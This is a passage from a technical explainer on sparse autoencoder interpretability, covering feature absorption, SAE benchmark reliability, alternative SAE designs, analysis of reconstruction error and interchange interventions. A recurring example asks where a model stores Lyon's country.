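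These rates all come from spelling, so they can't be used to estimate rates for countries or professions. Spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, because a common word is more likely than a city to have its own latent. But places belong to longer chains of categories, and each level is another feature that a specific latent can absorb. A researcher who needs a rate for countries should measure it on her own SAE, using a list of cities like RAVEL's, and report frequently and rarely mentioned cities separately, since the toy model predicts more absorption for common ones.

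### When a specific latent only weakens the general one

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which the general and specific latents both fire, but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. They studied SAEs trained on image representations, not on a model's recall of facts.

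They first built a hierarchy from pairs of latents in which the general one usually fires whenever the specific one does. This excludes most cases where the general latent fails to fire. For the remaining pairs, they measured how often the general latent fired at least as strongly as the specific one, and whether their activations rose and fell together. TopK SAEs scored low on both measures. Matryoshka SAEs were better at keeping the general latent active but still showed the soft form of absorption. An SAE with a built-in hierarchy also showed it, with general and specific latents that fired together but whose strengths were poorly correlated.

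Earlier theory predicts this pattern. In the proof that absorption lowers the loss, the general latent reads the direction $g - \delta s$. If the activation contains France with strength $a$ and Lyon with strength $b$, the "France" latent fires at

$$a - \delta b$$

until this reaches zero. With $a = 1$ and $\delta = 0.3$, it fires at 0.7 when Lyon has strength 1, 0.4 at strength 2 and 0.1 at strength 3. The "France" latent fades although $a$, the strength of France in the activation, never changes.

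The measurements don't fully establish that this is the cause. Suppression should make the two latents negatively correlated, but a weak correlation could mean that they respond to different evidence. In an example from Grandien and colleagues, a model can have stronger evidence that something is an egg than that it came from a chicken. The two latents' raw activations may also have different scales, which affects how often one exceeds the other.

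Text models allow a more direct test, which compares the "France" and "Lyon" latents across prompts where the probe detects France equally strongly at "Lyon". If the "France" latent is weaker where the "Lyon" latent is stronger, the dictionary is dividing a constant signal between them.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Comparisons between SAE designs depend on benchmark scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the metrics in SAEBench. Chanin, who also led the original absorption study, left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one fault rather than measuring general quality. The audit therefore provides no evidence for or against that score, but it shows how misleading similar scores can be.

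One part of the audit ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
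| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, success at changing the target attribute | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

RAVEL tests whether swapping latents between entities changes one attribute without changing the others. Its combined score is stable, but the part that measures successful changes is much noisier. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether removing the latents for one class damages only the probe for that class. With 50 latents, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score for a single comparison to be meaningful.

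Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. Sparse probing scores tracked how well an SAE had recovered those features. Targeted Probe Perturbation scores, at the standard setting of 10 latents, had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery. Spurious Correlation Removal, which tests whether removing latents can correct a biased classifier, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. Scores on the last two metrics also declined during training in some settings, and Chanin recommends against using either.

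Even the better metrics were poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance, and four of those were measures of reconstruction. A small advantage in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one design is better. An absorption rate for French cities would need to be measured again with new probes and new splits of the cities, because the noise in that score is still unknown.

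### What other SAE designs change

Several designs change how the SAE learns in order to reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs train a series of nested dictionaries, OrtSAE discourages similar decoder directions, and *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discourages similar latents from sharing a feature. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows a specific latent to fire only if its general latent does.

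| Design | Absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Lowest in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues | Worse than TopK at low L0 |
| OrtSAE | Higher than C2R | Close to a standard Batch TopK SAE |
| C2R | Lowest among the designs that kept full reconstruction quality | Close to a standard Batch TopK SAE |
| Tree SAE | Matches or beats the best earlier designs, according to Cao and colleagues | Competitive with the best earlier designs, according to Cao and colleagues |

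**Matryoshka SAEs.** In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the smallest dictionary contains 1/32 of the latents, or 2,048 out of 65,536, and has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If that dictionary has a latent for France but none for Lyon, its reconstruction would omit the country if the "France" latent didn't fire on "Lyon". Training therefore penalizes absorption in a way that standard SAE training doesn't. The protection is weaker if both latents are in the same dictionary, since the "Lyon" latent can then absorb France in that dictionary.

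Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs such as this one beat the others by 30 to 40% on absorption. At an L0 below 100, however, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less well than BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. The measure was *loss recovered*:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's prediction loss with the original activation, $H^*$ its loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero. A value of 1 means the reconstruction works as well as the original. Karvonen and colleagues found that most designs had similar scores at L0 values between 100 and 500. Jin and colleagues tested L0 values from 60 to 120, and only the Matryoshka SAEs lost quality. Above an L0 of 200, the Matryoshka design was often no better than the others on the full benchmark.

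A Matryoshka SAE could therefore remove the absorption for Lyon but leave more of the information about its country in the error term, in which case a more reliable "France" latent would help little. Loss recovered is an average over ordinary text, so it can't show whether this has happened for French cities. To find out, the researcher has to compute $p \cdot e$ for both SAEs.

**OrtSAE and C2R.** Full absorption gives the specific latent a decoder direction of $s + g$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general latent. OrtSAE penalises such similarities directly. C2R adds a term based on how strongly the latents fire across a whole batch of activations. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds a penalty in proportion to

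$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\right)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative, and $Z_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ over the batch.

The toy model's rates show why the batch matters. Out of 100 activations, suppose 20 contain France alone and 5 contain France and Lyon, all at strength 1:

| Penalty on the two latents | No absorption | Full absorption |
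|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations (L1) | 25 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 5√2 ≈ 27.1 |
| Sum of norms over the batch | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption. The sum of norms is lower when France stays in one latent than under full absorption, but it is lowest, at about 7.07, when the "France" latent loses a third of its activation on Lyon. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ discourages this partial absorption, because it reaches zero only when the two directions no longer overlap.

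Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of norms counteracts absorption under a condition that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs met. The pairs that didn't meet it had weak absorption. A researcher using C2R should therefore expect a "France" latent to fail to fire less often, but can't assume that its activation strength is accurate when it does fire.

The penalty is also limited because it considers only each latent's most similar latent. If a "Lyon" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "France" latent, its nearest neighbour may well be "Marseille" instead. Even if "France" were the nearest, $\rho_{ij}^2$ would be only 0.014. The penalty could therefore have little effect on absorption through a weakly aligned latent that fires very strongly, as with "short".

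Jin and colleagues also tested stronger versions of the penalty, applying it to all pairs of latents or removing the similarity factor. Both changes reduced absorption sharply but significantly damaged reconstruction. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 steadily reduced absorption without hurting reconstruction, though reconstruction began to worsen at 10. Five training runs at an L0 of 100 gave consistent results, and the method also worked on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. However, its score on RAVEL was about the same as a standard SAE's, so reducing absorption in spelling didn't make facts about cities and people easier to control. Jin and colleagues also cite gains on Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, but these are weak evidence given Chanin's audit.

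**Tree SAEs** prevent some absorption because a child latent can fire only when its parent fires. If "Lyon" is a child of "France", it can't fire without "France" firing too. But each latent has at most one parent, and Lyon is also a large city and a river port. Training assigns children partly by how much reconstruction loss accumulates where a parent fires, and moves children that have stopped firing. It may place "Lyon" under "large cities", and then nothing prevents the "Lyon" latent from absorbing France.

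The rule can also make a general latent fire when it shouldn't. Cao and colleagues found a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". One of its children was a latent for those political words, which could fire only if the time latent did. A weakly active "France" latent in a Tree SAE might therefore only be allowing one of its children to fire. To detect such pairs, Cao and colleagues train a probe for the child's concept and check whether the decoder directions of both parent and child align with it. For Lyon, the probe would be for the city. If the "France" latent's direction did not align with that probe, the latent would be poor evidence that the model represents the country there.

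## Measuring how much of the fact lies in the error term

In the worked example above, the error term held 40% of the country signal at "Lyon". A published reconstruction score can't reveal a gap like that. The usual score is explained variance, which is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$$

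where $\mu$ is the mean activation. The score averages over every direction in the activation and every token in the sample, and a single fact makes up very little of either. Suppose the activation at "Lyon" lies at a distance of 100 from the mean, and the country contributes a length of 5 along the probe direction. An SAE that reconstructs everything except the country has a squared error of 25 out of 10,000. It explains 99.75% of the variance at that very token and has lost the fact completely. In a sample of ordinary text, where few tokens name French cities, the loss would barely register.

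### Massive activations

In many models, *massive activations* inflate the score further. These are unusually large values in a few dimensions of the activation at a few tokens, often the first one in the text. They are mostly unrelated to what the text is about, and later tokens attend to the tokens where they occur. They are so large that they can account for most of the variance in the sample.

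Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in ten models. They took the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most, and called the variance outside it *content variance*. In the middle layers, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the total. If its share is $w_1$, the FVU splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

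The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first part was close to zero. That leaves

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

which matched the measured values to within 0.2%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, dividing by $1 - w_1$ multiplies the error by about 890. The SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. Information about a city's country would normally be in the content.

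These SAEs were small, with 14,336 latents and an L0 of 64, and saw only 5 million tokens in training, so larger dictionaries may leave less unexplained. The formula applies to any SAE that reconstructs PC1 well, though. Delisle and Tan also compared the two error measures in published dictionaries:

| Published SAEs | Content FVU divided by total FVU (median) |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02 to 1.05 |
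| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens included | 98.8 |

Much of the difference comes from how the developers prepared the activations. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation before encoding it. For one of these SAEs, the ratio was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. The developers of Qwen Scope removed extreme activations before training. When Delisle and Tan similarly dropped about 0.8% of activations in their evaluation, the ratio fell to around 1.03.

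A researcher should therefore check which tokens a published score includes and whether it was computed on rescaled activations. The city's position in the prompt also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Without a start-of-text token, the prompt "Lyon is a city in the country of" puts the name at the first position. "Lyon" could then have a massive activation, which would make a trace there hard to compare with traces from the middle of a text.

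Massive activations can also distort ablation results. A TopK SAE can reconstruct PC1 from several latents that each point partly along it, if their other components cancel out. Setting one of these latents to zero breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the latent looks important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects did not reappear in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. When looking for a latent that carries France, it therefore makes sense to exclude those whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This removed only 0.7% to 3.9% of the alive latents in the SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested, and 77.5% to 96% of the 50 most important remaining latents then reappeared across seeds.

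A more thorough remedy is to remove PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, to about 22% of the content variance, and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. One likely reason is that the SAE no longer needs latents for PC1. In three of the models, standard SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents for PC1 on tokens with massive activations.

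### Linear and nonlinear error

Knowing the size of the error doesn't tell a researcher what it contains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided it into two parts by fitting a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The linear fit also includes a constant. Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts helps separate missing features from other mistakes. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, that feature stays in the error whenever the activation contains it, and a linear map can copy it from the activation if it has a direction mostly to itself. Mistakes in choosing latents or setting their strengths depend on the activation in a more complicated way, so they should end up mainly in the nonlinear part.

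Engels and colleagues tested SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on about 247,000 activations. The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They used only tokens after position 200 in each text. This excludes the massive activations at the first position, so PC1 probably had little influence on these figures.

| | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
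|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wider SAE at the same L0 | Shrinks | Roughly constant in the middle layers tested, with some decline in other layers |
| Variance unexplained by a new SAE trained on this part | About 54% | About 59% |
| Effect on next-token loss | In proportion to its size, or slightly more | In proportion to its size |
| Probable content | Features without a latent, plus dense structure | Mostly errors that the SAE introduces |

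Researchers replaced the activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with the reconstruction plus either the linear or nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much of the lost prediction quality came back. Both parts affected the model's predictions, so a researcher can't dismiss the nonlinear part as noise.

The last row of the table is a hypothesis, which Engels and colleagues supported with a simulation. They added known amounts of noise to artificial activations and to the reconstructions of those activations. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. But noise in the activations also slightly affected the estimate of SAE mistakes, so the separation isn't perfect.

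Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. A slower, more accurate method of choosing latents, with the same decoder directions, lowered total FVU by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. SAE reconstructions from the preceding layer and sublayers predicted only 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error.

Later work has found the same kind of linear structure on specialised text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) repeated the decomposition for SAEs trained on medical questions and compared them with Gemma Scope. The Gemma Scope SAEs left more linearly predictable error, as expected if general dictionaries lack latents for many medical concepts. Delisle and Tan (2026) don't separate linear from nonlinear error, but they show that substantial content error remains even after correcting for PC1.

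The same split can be applied to the country signal in the error:

$$p \cdot e = p \cdot Bx + p \cdot (e - Bx)$$

If the first term accounts for most of the country signal across French cities, the SAE misses the signal systematically, and a wider dictionary has a fair chance of recovering it. If the second term is larger, the average trends suggest that extra width will help less.

A wider SAE may still fail on the same cities. Engels and colleagues found that the size of a small SAE's error on a given token predicted the size of a larger SAE's error on that token well. So if three dictionaries of different widths all fail to reconstruct the country at "Lyon", those failures are not independent evidence.

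### Comparison with random errors

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions. To judge whether the change is large, a researcher needs to compare it with the effect of another error vector of the same length. Wes Gurnee did this in GPT-2 small and found that SAE errors changed the next-token probabilities much more than random errors of the same length. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose something important to the model's predictions.

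Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. A random error points in any direction with equal probability. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model may hardly respond to changes in directions that activations rarely take. They therefore used two more realistic kinds of error:

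- the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts;
- the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

They scaled these to the length of the SAE error and measured the effect over about 2 million tokens. The more realistic errors had an effect on predictions that was generally much closer to that of the SAE errors. At layer 6 the effects were nearly the same, but results varied considerably between layers. Averages may also hide individual tokens on which the SAE does much worse.

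SAE errors are therefore probably not uniquely harmful, at least at some layers. They still have about as much effect as moving the activation the same distance along a difference between two real texts, and such a difference could easily include the country of a city. A test on Lyon should therefore use a realistic control, such as the difference between the activations for two Japanese cities, scaled to the length of Lyon's error. That difference has a realistic direction but should contain little information about countries.

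### Three tests for a single fact

**Apply the probe to all three vectors.** The researcher takes the probe direction $p$, fitted on the original activations, and projects the activation, the reconstruction and the error onto it. The share of the signal in the error is

$$\frac{p \cdot (e_{\text{Lyon}} - \bar{e})}{p \cdot (x_{\text{Lyon}} - \bar{x})}$$

where the bars again mark averages over cities outside France. In the earlier example with Lyon, this was 2.0 out of 5.0, or 40%, and the reconstruction accounted for the other 60%. The researcher should keep the same probe throughout, because a new probe trained on the reconstructions could succeed by recognising the city even if the original country signal is gone.

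This test is quick and works at every layer, but it shows only where the signal is readable, not whether the model uses it.

The researcher can test the reconstruction by running the prompt, replacing the activation $x$ at "Lyon" in layer L with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and letting the later layers continue from there. If the model still answers "France", the latents and bias are enough to support the answer. If it doesn't, the SAE has lost information the model needed to answer, as happens with some knowledge about cities in GPT-2 small.

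Like the ablation test for absorption, this test is informative only at layers where replacing the whole activation at "Lyon" with the activation at a city outside France changes the model's answer.

A wrong answer after the substitution also has more than one possible cause. The country may have been in the error, or the substitution may have disturbed the model in some other way. Suppose the model names the right country for all of 100 cities. It does so for 70 of them after the researcher substitutes the reconstructions, and for 92 after she adds realistic control errors of the same length. A disturbance of that size would then explain about 8 of the 30 failures. To examine the other 22, she can keep the original activation and remove only the country signal that is in the error:

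$$x' = x - \left[p \cdot (e - \bar{e})\right] p$$

If this also leads to wrong answers, the lost country signal is a plausible cause. If the model still answers correctly, either the part of the signal that remains in the reconstruction is enough or the model relies on something the probe doesn't measure, perhaps the city's identity, from which a later layer could look up the country.

**Swap only the error between two cities.** The researcher combines the reconstruction for Lyon with the error for Osaka, and the reverse:

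$$\hat{x}_{\text{Lyon}} + e_{\text{Osaka}} \qquad\qquad \hat{x}_{\text{Osaka}} + e_{\text{Lyon}}$$

She then measures the model's score for "France" minus its score for "Japan". Invented results might look like this:

| Reconstruction from | Error from | Score for "France" minus "Japan" |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Lyon | +5 |
| Lyon | Osaka | +1 |
| Osaka | Lyon | −1 |
| Osaka | Osaka | −5 |

Swapping both parts changes the score by 10. Swapping only the error changes it by 4, so in this case the error accounts for 40% of the effect. The model's answer in the second row is still "France" despite the swap, so recording only the answers would wrongly suggest that the error had no influence. Real effects won't add up this neatly, because later layers don't respond linearly, so it helps to report the effect of swapping the error with each city's reconstruction in place.

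Swapping has an advantage over deleting because the model still receives an error term from a real city. But the model never produces this combination of reconstruction and error by itself, so a control is necessary. Swapping errors between Lyon and Marseille should leave the country unchanged. If that swap also lowers the score for "France" substantially, the mismatch between reconstruction and error causes some of the drop seen when swapping between countries.

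### Why the latents may hold a fact that is also in the error

Finding a country in the error doesn't show that the latents lack it. If a latent fires too weakly, some of its direction remains in the error. Suppose the activation contains France with strength $a$ along direction $g$, and the "France" latent reconstructs only a fraction $1 - s$ of it. Then

$$\underbrace{a\,g}_{\text{activation}} = \underbrace{(1-s)\,a\,g}_{\text{latent}} + \underbrace{s\,a\,g}_{\text{error}}$$

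With $s = 0.1$, the latent contains 90% of the signal and the error contains the other 10%. A classifier trained on the errors could still separate French cities from others with high accuracy. For example, if the error's projection is 0.5 higher on average for French cities, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group, a threshold halfway between the two averages classifies over 99% of cities correctly. Accuracy is high because the leftover signal is consistent, even though it is small, so the researcher needs to compare the *sizes* of the projections rather than rely on accuracy.

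Weak firing used to be common because SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes latent activations towards zero. It is less clear how much weak firing remains in newer SAEs. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, whereas O'Neill and colleagues calculated the best overall rescaling and found almost no systematic shrinkage in Gemma Scope. These findings are compatible. If a reconstruction lacks 19% of the squared length because some features have no latent, it will be 10% shorter even if every latent fires at the right strength. Neither average shows whether the "France" latent fires too weakly on French cities.

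To find out, the researcher can compare that latent's contribution with the error across many French cities. Some possible patterns are:

| Contribution of "France" latent along $p$ | Country signal in the error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 for most French cities | About 0.5 for the same cities | The latent fires slightly too weakly |
| 4.5 for most French cities, 0 for Lyon | About 0.5 for most, 5.0 for Lyon | The SAE misses the signal for Lyon |
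| 0 for all French cities | About 5.0 for all | The dictionary doesn't represent the country |
| 5.5 for most French cities | About −0.5 for the same cities | The latent fires too strongly |

In the first case, multiplying the latent's activation by 1.11 should remove most of the country signal from the error. In the last case, the error is negative because it cancels the excess. A partly absorbed attribute can also make the error negative at a single token, for example if a "Lyon" latent adds France to the reconstruction of a person's surname.

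The linear part of the error needs the same caution, because a constant fraction $s$ of a feature is a linear function of the activation, so weak firing also counts as linear error. Engels and colleagues checked whether shrinkage could explain their overall result. If it did, the predicted error should point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5. Shrinkage therefore does not fully explain the result on average, but it might for a single latent.

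### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

Researchers can include the error in their analysis instead of ignoring it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) does this to explain how a small model, Pythia-70M, makes verbs agree with their subjects. A *sparse feature circuit* is a graph of the latents that contribute to a particular output and the connections between them. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the model's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and gave the error at each of these places its own node. Since the reconstruction and the error add up to the original activation, the graph describes the complete model. Attribution graphs, another way to represent such circuits, also include error nodes.

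They built a circuit as follows:

1. Take two prompts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers".
2. For each latent and each error node, estimate how much the output would change if that node took the value it has in the other prompt. This is the node's *indirect effect*.
3. Keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Set all other nodes to their average values and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

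The last step gives the circuit's *faithfulness*:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures the model's preference for the correct verb, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model.

With error nodes included, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream errors, performance dropped severely, and even large circuits could no longer reach high faithfulness. Removing the errors for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This makes sense because the residual stream carries everything the previous layers have added, while the output of a single sublayer is only one addition to it. The errors made up only 1 to 15% of the variance in these activations,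 so this is another case where there was an important loss despite a fairly good reconstruction score.

A circuit with error nodes can therefore be faithful without being fully explained, because each error node is an entire vector with no label. If the error at "Lyon" has a large effect on the score for "France", it may contain the country, the city's identity or something the model needs for any answer. Projecting the error onto $p$ and swapping only that component between cities can help distinguish these possibilities.

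Some of the circuit's most important nodes were still latents. Removing a few of them eliminated the model's performance even when all the errors stayed in place. An answer can therefore depend on both the latents and the errors, so showing that one is necessary doesn't show that the other is unnecessary.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines the same kind of grammatical task in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the residual stream errors from the circuit completely destroyed performance, as in the smaller model, but restoring a small group of latents in the later middle layers fully repaired it. The errors apparently mattered because those later latents depended on them. The errors may contain intermediate versions of features that the model builds over several layers. Alternatively, removing them may merely have disturbed the input to the later SAEs enough to stop the right latents from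 firing.

The first explanation would be especially important for facts. Information about Lyon's country might be in the error at layer 8 and in a "France" latent at layer 12. A researcher who read only the latents would conclude that the model recalled the fact between the two layers, although it was already present at layer 8 in a form that layer's SAE couldn't represent.

### Training the dictionary on one domain

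If the error contains the country because the dictionary lacks suitable latents, training the SAE on more relevant text should reduce the error. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on 195,000 medical questions, about 50 million tokens, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. At comparable widths and L0 values, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope and preserved more of the models' prediction quality. They also had latents for specific topics such as infectious mononucleosis.

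The advantage may be smaller on other medical text. About 94% of the training examples came from a single collection of exam questions, and all the examples had the same format. An SAE trained on this material can learn its style as well as its medical content, which Gemma Scope's training did not particularly encourage.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a smaller amount of specialised text by starting from a general SAE. They took 9,200 tokens of physics papers as examples, searched a large web corpus for similar passages, and continued training the SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. Matching passages by meaning gave better results than matching by keywords, especially on physics text in a different format. Repeated training on the original examples improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the other format, which suggests that the SAE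 was learning the style of the examples.

The specialised SAE also covered a higher proportion of the rare words in the physics papers than an SAE that had continued training on general text. Muhamed and colleagues counted a word as covered if it was among the ten that some latent promoted most strongly in the model's output. This measures coverage of vocabulary, though, and a latent that promotes "Lyon" does not necessarily represent the country Lyon is in.

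They also tried a training objective that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. For $N$ examples with losses $\mathcal{L}_1, \dots, \mathcal{L}_N$, it is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average loss. As $t$ increases, it approaches the largest loss in the batch, so the SAE can't achieve a low loss by reconstructing only common cases. Muhamed and colleagues report better coverage of rare concepts but less precise control over individual ones.

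For Lyon, the training text could be passages about places in many countries. Text about France alone would work poorly because "in France" would apply to nearly everything, and the SAE could put much of that fact in its bias. Holding out some cities and text formats for testing would also let the researcher tell whether a smaller error comes from better coverage of countries or from familiarity with the training text.

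Specialised training could also move the country signal from the error into the "Lyon" latent, while the "France" latent stays inactive. Names such as "Lyon" are far more common in specialised training data, so more cities should get their own latents, which can then absorb the country. O'Neill and colleagues expected narrower training to reduce absorption, but their measurements of reconstruction, interpretability and linear error don't test this. A researcher who trains a specialised SAE should recompute all the contributions along $p$, because a drop in $p \cdot e$ shows only that the signal has left the error, not which latent now has it.

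## Swapping latents to test whether they carry the fact

A researcher can test whether the model takes its answer from particular latents by replacing their values with those from another city and checking whether the answer changes to match. This is an *interchange intervention*, like the swap of error terms between Lyon and Osaka.

For Lyon and Tokyo, she runs "Tokyo is a large city" and records the latents at "Tokyo". She then runs "Lyon is a city in the country of", overwrites the chosen latents at "Lyon" with the recorded values, decodes the result and runs the later layers. If the model answers "Japan", the chosen latents affect which country it names. But the model could also answer "Japan" if the latents encode Tokyo's identity and a later layer uses it to look up the country. In that case, the swap may also change what the model says about the city's language, continent and everything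 else.

### Cause and isolation

RAVEL, the benchmark that supplied the list of cities earlier, deals with this by repeating the same swap on prompts about other attributes, such as "People in Lyon speak". With Lyon as the base city and Tokyo as the source, Huang and colleagues compute three scores:

- *Cause* is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the source city's value ("Japan").
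- *Isolation* is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the model keeps the base city's value ("French"), averaged over those attributes.
- The *disentanglement score* is the mean of the two.

A latent for the country should score high on both. Latents for the city's identity should score high on cause and low on isolation.

A perfect score may be impossible. Changing only the country would require the model to place Lyon in both Japan and Europe, and it may not store a city's country and continent separately. In Llama 2 7B, none of the supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though language and continent could be separated. So if a swap meant to change only the country also changes the language, the cause may be the model's own representation rather than the SAE.

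### Choosing what to swap

A dictionary has thousands of latents, and the researcher has to decide which of them to swap. Huang and colleagues picked those that a sparse linear classifier used to predict the attribute. Later work mostly learns the choice from the swaps themselves, with a *binary mask*. Each latent gets one trainable number $m_i$, which sets how much of the source city's value it receives:

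$$f_i = \bigl(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\bigr)\, f_i^{\text{base}} + \sigma(m_i/T)\, f_i^{\text{source}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the mask so that the model gives the desired answers after the swap. Meanwhile the temperature $T$ falls, which pushes every $\sigma(m_i/T)$ towards 0 or 1, so that each latent ends up either in the mask or out of it.

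*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) doesn't use an SAE. It learns a set of perpendicular directions in the activation itself and swaps the part of the activation that lies along them. If the rows of $W$ are those directions, each of length 1, the new activation is

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + W^{\top}W\,(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

With a single row $p$, the swap replaces the base city's projection $p \cdot x$ with the source city's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. DAS trains $W$ on swaps with known right answers, while an SAE learns its directions without labels, so researchers use DAS as an upper reference. If DAS can separate two attributes at some layer and a mask over the SAE's latents can't, the SAE's dictionary is probably at fault.

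The results of DAS depend on its training objective. When Huang and colleagues trained it on Llama 2 7B only to change the country, it succeeded on 83.8% of swaps between unseen cities (cause) but preserved the other attributes only 30.1% of the time (isolation). Multi-task DAS, their version that also trains for isolation, lowered cause to 65.6% and raised isolation to 82.7%.

### The study of GPT-2 small

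In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger applied these tools to two attributes, country and continent. GPT-2 small is a weak model, so they put five solved examples before each question, beginning with "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". They kept only the 40 cities that had single-token names and whose country and continent the model then got right. From these they built 1,600 swaps targeting the country and 1,600 targeting the continent, and used 70% of the swaps for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

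The four SAEs differ mainly in how their developers trained them. OpenAI's is a TopK SAE, and Joseph Bloom's is a standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. Two come from Apollo Research, which trained them "end to end" to keep the model's output the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. One of these, marked "+ds" below, was also trained to preserve the activations in later layers. As a baseline, Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask over the plain coordinates of the activation, which they call neurons. They used DAS, with its own mask, as the upper reference.

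They also measured how often the model still knew each attribute when it received the SAE's reconstruction with no swap at all. These were the results at layer 1, in percent:

| Layer 1 | Score, country as target | Score, continent as target | Country known after reconstruction | Continent known after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
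| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 95 | 95 |
| Apollo SAE (+ds) | 59 | 57 | 1 | 0 |
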